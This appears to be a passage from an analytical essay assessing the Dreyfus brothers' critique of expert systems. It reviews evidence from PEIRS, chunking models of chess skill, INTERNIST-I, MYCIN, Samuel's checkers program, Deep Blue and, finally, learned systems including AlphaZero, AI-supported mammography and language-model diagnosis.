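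PEIRS, the successor to Garvan ES1, used this method for thyroid tests, blood gases and several other groups of tests. In nine months of operation it acquired more than 950 rules. A staff pathologist with no programming skills maintained it during the normal working day, without a knowledge engineer. That is about 24 rules a week, compared with the two a week that Michie had estimated for an older knowledge base, although a ripple-down rule is smaller because it has to be right in only one part of the program. The main difficulty was that the pathologist had to enter rules more than once for reports that needed several comments. A later version of the method allows several conclusions for one case.

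These figures show that an expert can keep adding rules quickly, but not that the program's comments were as good as the pathologist's. The Dreyfuses argue that experts asked for general rules fall back on the ones they learned as students. The method still avoids this problem, because the expert only has to say how two cases differ.

This method doesn't solve the problem of holistic recognition, because someone must first decide which features make up a case. Richards says that a knowledge engineer will probably help with that. In pathology the laboratory has already done most of this, because each case arrives as a list of test results. But a nurse who feels that a patient looks wrong may not be able to point to anything on the list. The exceptions may also never run out. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, from the same line of research, describes an attempt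 to make such a program recognise when a case is beyond its competence and ask for help.

### Chunks and whole positions

Psychologists had their own accounts of how experts see what to do, and Herbert Simon's was the most influential. Simon had been on bad terms with Hubert Dreyfus since the 1960s, but Gobet and Chassy point out that the two agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought that expert intuition is fast, fluent and mainly perceptual, and that it takes a great deal of practice.

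Simon and the Dreyfuses disagreed about what the expert perceives. According to Simon's chunking theory, experts have the same narrow attention and small short-term memory as everyone else, but they have learned a huge number of patterns, or chunks, each made up of a few elements. Many chunks are paired with an action. For instance, a chess player may have learned through slow analysis that a certain arrangement of pawns in front of the king makes a bishop sacrifice worth considering. Later, the player thinks of the sacrifice on seeing the pattern, and on Simon's account intuition is nothing more than this recognition. Each pairing of pattern and action is an if-then rule, so on this theory experts do use rules.

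The Dreyfuses objected that a chess position contains several chunks that suggest different moves, and that Simon had not explained how the player chooses among them. They also objected that each chunk is defined without regard to the rest of the board. In their view, a player remembers the position as "an unanalyzable whole".

CHUMP, a program Gobet and Jansen wrote in 1994, partly answered the first objection. It learned patterns, or chunks, from master games, together with the moves that went with them. When the chunks in a position suggested different moves, it chose by counting how many chunks favoured each move and how often it had seen each chunk paired with that move. This showed that chunks can yield a single move. But CHUMP didn't look ahead, and it played badly. Its results don't settle whether chess takes more than recognising patterns or the patterns it had learned were too crude.

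Gobet and Simon later tried to meet the second objection with larger structures called templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pieces that nearly always appear in a certain type of position, and slots for the ones that vary. It is closer to a whole position, but it is still made of parts. Their program CHREST learns chunks and templates by scanning master games, without a person selecting them. It also imitates how masters look at the board, with a simulated eye that rests on one spot for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for human masters. That is impressive as a model of looking and remembering, but it doesn't show that the program can choose moves as well as a master.

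Chunking theory supports part of the Dreyfuses' argument about expert systems. If expertise consists of chunks, a machine could in principle have it, which counts against their broader claim. But Gobet and Chassy assume that people are not conscious of the processes by which they learn and recognise chunks, so an expert could hardly dictate tens of thousands of them to a knowledge engineer. CHREST gets its chunks from games rather than from interviews with masters.

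### Do experts calculate?

Gobet and Chassy also attacked the five-stage model. The Dreyfuses say that learners move from abstract rules to concrete cases. In physics the order seems to be reversed, because novices sort problems by their surface details while experts sort them by the abstract principle underneath. Gobet and Chassy also found little evidence for distinct stages. The Dreyfuses had admitted that a person can be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another, but this makes it unclear what it means to reach a stage.

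System builders and psychologists mainly complained that the Dreyfus brothers underrated conscious analysis. The evidence from chess is mixed. In one study, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 percent. In another, results in games played at about five seconds a move shared 81 percent of their variance with ordinary ratings. Strong players evidently see a lot very quickly. But the 81 percent figure shows that fast chess ranks players in much the same order, which could happen even if everyone played worse, and other studies found that players do get worse with less time to think. In controlled experiments by Robbins and colleagues, players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied their conscious attention. This is much better evidence than the brothers' example of one master who added up numbers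 while playing, although the experiments used tactical positions, where calculation matters most.

The dispute peaked in 2018, when Gobet wrote that the Dreyfuses believed experts neither search ahead nor think analytically, and that they had ignored the evidence collected since the 1940s by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Dreyfus and Rousse called this "a complete caricature". They pointed to the section on deliberative rationality in *Mind over Machine*, and to a 1982 paper in which Stuart Dreyfus had discussed de Groot approvingly.

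Gobet (2018) returned to the book in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*. He thought there was nothing to argue about for normal situations, since Stuart had written in 2004 that an expert "does not even think". For other situations, he found two statements in the book that he could not reconcile. The brothers wrote that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving" and that conscious calculation pulls experts back to a lower level, but a few pages later they described chess masters calculating sequences of moves. Gobet said the 1982 paper made matters worse, because it showed that the brothers had known about de Groot's results and left them out of the book.

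Dreyfus and Rousse have a point when they call Gobet's summary a caricature. It was too strong, because the book does say that masters calculate. The contradiction may also be less serious than Gobet thought. Working out what the board will look like in three moves is different from adding up features to decide whether the result is good, and the Dreyfus brothers may have meant that experts do the first and avoid the second. But they used "calculation" for both, so a reader could reasonably see a contradiction.

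De Groot's results are harder to dismiss. He asked players to think aloud while they chose a move, and all of the standard transcripts contain search. Gobet notes that at least one of the positions was normal, and that several players said it reminded them of positions they knew. According to the model, an expert shouldn't need to calculate in such a position. The players were choosing moves, as they do in a game, though thinking aloud may have made them deliberate more than usual.

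Yet Gobet also quotes de Groot's remark that most skills depend largely on "a system of methods that one cannot explicitly describe". The brothers could have used this remark to support their argument.

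## How programs have performed against human experts

The Dreyfuses predicted that expert systems would stop improving at a level between beginners and the experts who supplied the rules. In *Mindless Machines*, they wrote that this had already happened "again and again", and gave examples from mining, medicine, checkers and chess.

Their mining example was Prospector, which used geologists' rules to look for mineral deposits. CBS News had reported that it found molybdenum at Mount Tolman in Washington state. The brothers pointed out that the program's users had given it information about the deposit, that it had mapped only the undrilled parts, and that the metal lay too deep to be worth mining. These facts weaken the news story, but later drilling showed that the map was basically right. By the brothers' own account, nobody had compared Prospector with human experts, so it is unclear how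 they knew it was worse than the experts.

### INTERNIST-I and the hospital cases

The Dreyfuses report a comparison between physicians and INTERNIST-I, a diagnostic program for internal medicine. Pathologists had confirmed 43 diagnoses in 19 patients. The program missed 18 of the diagnoses, clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital missed 15, and a committee of medical experts missed 8.

The figures come from Miller, Pople and Myers's 1982 paper, *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. The Dreyfuses copied them correctly but described the test slightly inaccurately. The program worked from case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1969. These records gave each patient's history and examination as well as laboratory results. The clinicians were the doctors at the hospital that treated the patients. The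 "committee" was really the discussants, specialists who each worked through a case for an audience before hearing the pathologists' findings.

INTERNIST-I had a profile of each disease, listing the findings that can occur with it. Each finding had one number for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. Alcoholic hepatitis, for example, gained 4 points for jaundice, 10 for spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin, and 20 for Mallory bodies, an abnormality in a liver biopsy. If the patient had no history of chronic alcoholism, which most people with the disease have, it lost 15, leaving 19. A disease also lost between 2 and 40 points for every finding it couldn't explain. Once a disease was 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program diagnosed it, treated all the findings on its profile as explained, and started again on the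 rest.

Miller and colleagues counted wrong diagnoses as well as missed ones:

| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Total errors | 29 | 28 | 21 |

INTERNIST-I missed three more diagnoses than the clinicians, which is very little evidence that it performed worse. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way (a rough calculation, since several diagnoses came from the same patient). The program also made fewer wrong diagnoses than the clinicians, which almost cancels the difference, but the Dreyfuses left this out. The program missed ten more diagnoses than the discussants. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, and it supports the view that INTERNIST-I fell short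 of good specialists.

The choice of cases favoured the program. Miller and colleagues kept only the 19 of 42 cases whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base, because they considered it unfair to test the program on diseases that had not been entered yet. That is reasonable for a test of the program's reasoning, but a hospital would have had to diagnose the other 23 patients too.

Nobody seems to have given the 19 cases to Jack Myers, the physician whose diagnostic skill INTERNIST-I was supposed to capture. The Dreyfuses needed a comparison with "the very experts whose knowledge" the program used, but the study compared it with other doctors. Myers and his students had also drawn much of the program's knowledge from the medical literature.

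The kinds of mistakes the program made fit the Dreyfuses' argument better than the totals do. Its most frequent mistake, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that results from liver failure, and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. But low potassium helps bring on the disorder, so the program should have searched for a separate cause of the low potassium. Miller and colleagues wrote that the program worked with "tunnel vision", because it evaluated one group of competing diseases at a time and never the whole patient. The Dreyfuses used the same phrase for a danger that experts try to guard against. Miller and colleagues, however, expected to fix the problem by adding causes and intermediate states of illness to the knowledge base.

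More than a decade later, such programs still missed many diagnoses. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (1994), Berner, Webster and colleagues tested four programs, including QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-I, on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had prepared. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 percent, and on average the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and accepted as relevant. Because the experts' own lists were the standard, it was difficult for any program to outperform them.

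### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel started work on a checkers program in 1947. He asked master players for rules of thumb, such as when to give up a piece for a better position. The program then played many games against itself, adjusting the weight of each rule, until it could beat Samuel. It could not beat the masters, and the Dreyfuses treated this as a typical result for an expert system.

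Dreyfus and Dreyfus give conflicting accounts of the crucial match. In 1984 they wrote that the program had once defeated a state champion and had tied with a former world champion, but that the world champion, in Samuel's words, "turned around and defeated the program in six mail games". In a later revision of *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, they apply the same quotation to the state champion. The later version makes more sense, because a player who "turned around" and won had presumably just lost. It also supports the brothers' argument better, because losing to a state champion places the program further from the top than losing only to the world champion.

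A few games against human experts are not much evidence about what game-playing programs could become. Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, combined hand-written evaluation rules with deep search and a library of solved endgames. It won the man-machine world title in 1994, when the human champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six draws.

### MYCIN among the specialists

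*Mindless Machines* lists MYCIN among the expert systems but does not mention how well it had done in a test five years earlier. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked select ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford who had not worked on the program then chose drugs for each patient from the same written summary. The eight were five infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions judged them all without knowing who had written each one, or that one came from a computer.

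The judges accepted 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 percent, and the best of them got 62.5 percent. The resident got 45 percent and the student 30 percent. MYCIN's drugs also covered the infection in all ten cases, while two of the five specialists failed to cover it in at least one.

This result is a serious problem for the claim that expert systems are "never as good as experts". It does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, because it led the best of them by only 2 judgments out of 80, on just ten patients. The judges also disagreed a great deal. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, MYCIN's builders calculated that two judges would agree on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. They then scored the judges' own prescriptions by how many of the other judges accepted them, and half of the judges scored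 higher than MYCIN. These judges may have had an advantage, since nothing prevented them from looking at the ten prescriptions before choosing their own.

The builders had good reason to conceal which advice was the program's. In two earlier studies, the evaluators knew they were assessing a computer and approved about 75 percent of its advice. One complained that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", and said you would have to see the patient to judge. The Dreyfuses could make a similar objection to the meningitis study, where the Stanford specialists had only a written summary and could not use what they would have noticed at the bedside. The doctors who treated the patients did see them, but the judges accepted only 57.5 percent of those doctors' prescriptions. However, the treating doctors were not necessarily specialists, and they tended to prescribe more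 drugs than the patient needed.

The study also tested more than rules taken from experts. Yu and colleagues say that MYCIN's knowledge of meningitis came from specialists' experience, supplemented by published cases and hundreds of hospital records. It may have included knowledge that no specialist would have given in an interview.

Hubert Dreyfus later accepted that MYCIN had been successful. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998), he said it succeeded only because it dealt with a circumscribed area that does not require common sense. This may well be true, but it concedes a good deal of the brothers' earlier claim that expert systems fall short in every field where people become experts through experience. Expert systems are by definition programs for narrow fields, so how much of the claim still holds depends on how many fields are narrow enough to be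 exceptions.

Despite good results on paper, few, if any, of these programs were acting as consultants to physicians, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

### Soybeans, formulas and Deep Blue

An experiment on soybean diseases separates two of the Dreyfuses' doubts that are easy to confuse. In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*, Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared two sets of diagnostic rules. They obtained one by questioning a plant pathologist, as knowledge engineers usually did. A computer program derived the other from 290 diagnosed cases, each described by 35 features such as the time of year and the condition of the leaves. On 340 new cases, the program's rules ranked the right disease first about 98 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for the pathologist's rules.

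The result supports the brothers' doubt that experts can state what they know, because a knowledge engineer who relied on the rules the pathologist stated in the interview would have ended up with a mediocre program. But it counts against their doubt that any number of rules could capture what an expert knows, because the better program also consisted of if-then rules and did the job quite well.

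Slatter took the experiment as a sign that programs could already improve on human experts in some simple tasks. This slightly overstates the result, because the experiment compared two sets of rules and did not compare either with the pathologist diagnosing plants. He also notes that a specialist usually chooses the features and examples for this kind of program, so the Dreyfuses could reply that people still did the hard part, deciding what to look at.

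The formulas fitted to experts' past judgments, which Bolger reviewed, also avoid the need to interview experts. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists and trainees who tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their answers to a personality questionnaire. Their judgments correlated with the actual diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the formulas that imitated them reached 0.31. Dawes and Corrigan (1974), in *Linear Models in Decision Making*, then reported that giving every item equal weight raised the correlation to 0.34. So the formulas can't have owed much to any subtle weighing of evidence by the psychologists, since adding up sensible items the same way every time was enough. All of these correlations are low, though, so the formulas outperformed psychologists who showed little expertise at this task.

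The result in chess was clearer. After beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984, the master David Levy concluded that programmers should study and imitate how human masters think, and the Dreyfuses quoted him with approval. IBM's Deep Blue mostly didn't imitate human thinking, though grandmasters helped its engineers build and tune the some 8,000 features it used to score positions. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and in May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½.

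Deep Blue was stronger than the grandmasters who had advised its builders, so the prediction that no program using experts' rules would surpass those experts was, read literally, wrong. But Deep Blue, like Cray Blitz, relied mainly on search, and the features alone would probably have made a weak player. The match bears more on the brothers' confidence that machines could not reach the top in chess than on interviews with experts.

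### Programs that learn from examples

The objection to rules does not apply to learned systems, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples or from practice. Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished two old factions in AI, one that used computers to manipulate symbols and another that used them to model the brain, mainly with artificial neural networks. A trainer gives a network situations paired with the right responses, and a learning procedure adjusts the strength of the network's connections until it produces those responses itself, so nobody has to state a theory of the field.

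In their 1992 essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed this but doubted that networks would generalise as people do. They retold what they called a legend about a network that the US army trained to spot tanks among trees. It did well on the first set of photographs but failed on a new set. Someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also argued that two networks can give the same answers on every training case and completely different answers on new ones, whereas human experts mostly agree with each other even though each has seen different cases.

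The Dreyfuses attributed this agreement partly to the similar instruction that experts receive as beginners, and suggested that a network should also learn concepts and rules before it learns from cases. They did not expect general artificial intelligence in the following century, but they saw no theoretical reason why networks could not become experts in isolated fields such as chess.

The Dreyfuses were right about chess but wrong about the need for instruction. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess far better than any human by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. A program can play millions of chess games and always find out who won, but it can't practice medicine this way.

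Breast cancer screening is a better test of whether a learned system generalises to new people. Gommers and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial is far larger and more realistic than the tests of INTERNIST-I and MYCIN, and it shows that the program generalised well enough to help radiologists. It doesn't compare the program alone with radiologists, because radiologists worked in both groups.

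Nori and colleagues (2025), researchers at Microsoft, compared a program directly with doctors in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, using the same kind of published hospital case as Miller and colleagues. They turned 304 of these cases into exercises in which the doctor or the program starts with a short description and has to ask questions and order tests. A system built on OpenAI's language model o3 reached the right diagnosis in 80 percent of cases, while 21 practising physicians averaged 20 percent.

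The physicians were generalists who could not look anything up or consult a colleague, so the fair comparison is with a generalist working alone, not with the specialists who discussed such cases in 1969. The test was also a written exercise with no patient present, as in the MYCIN study. Even so, a gap of 60 percentage points on 304 cases is very different from a gap of three diagnoses on 19.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude, a learned system, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that no expert had been able to settle since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

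Language models complicate the Dreyfuses' contrast between rules and experience. They are trained on enormous amounts of text, including textbooks, case reports and experts' explanations of their own decisions. Much of their ability therefore comes from what experts have put into words, but no knowledge engineer had to turn those words into a consistent set of rules.

Written instructions can still affect how such models perform. Nori and colleagues told o3 to act as a panel of five doctors, one of whom argued against the leading diagnosis while another monitored costs. The panel raised o3's accuracy only from about 79 to 80 percent, but it cut the cost of the tests by about 70 percent. A more expensive version of the panel reached 85.5 percent accuracy. The instructions described how to approach a diagnosis and contained few of the medical rules of thumb that knowledge engineers had tried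 to collect, so the experiment does not show how much those rules would add.
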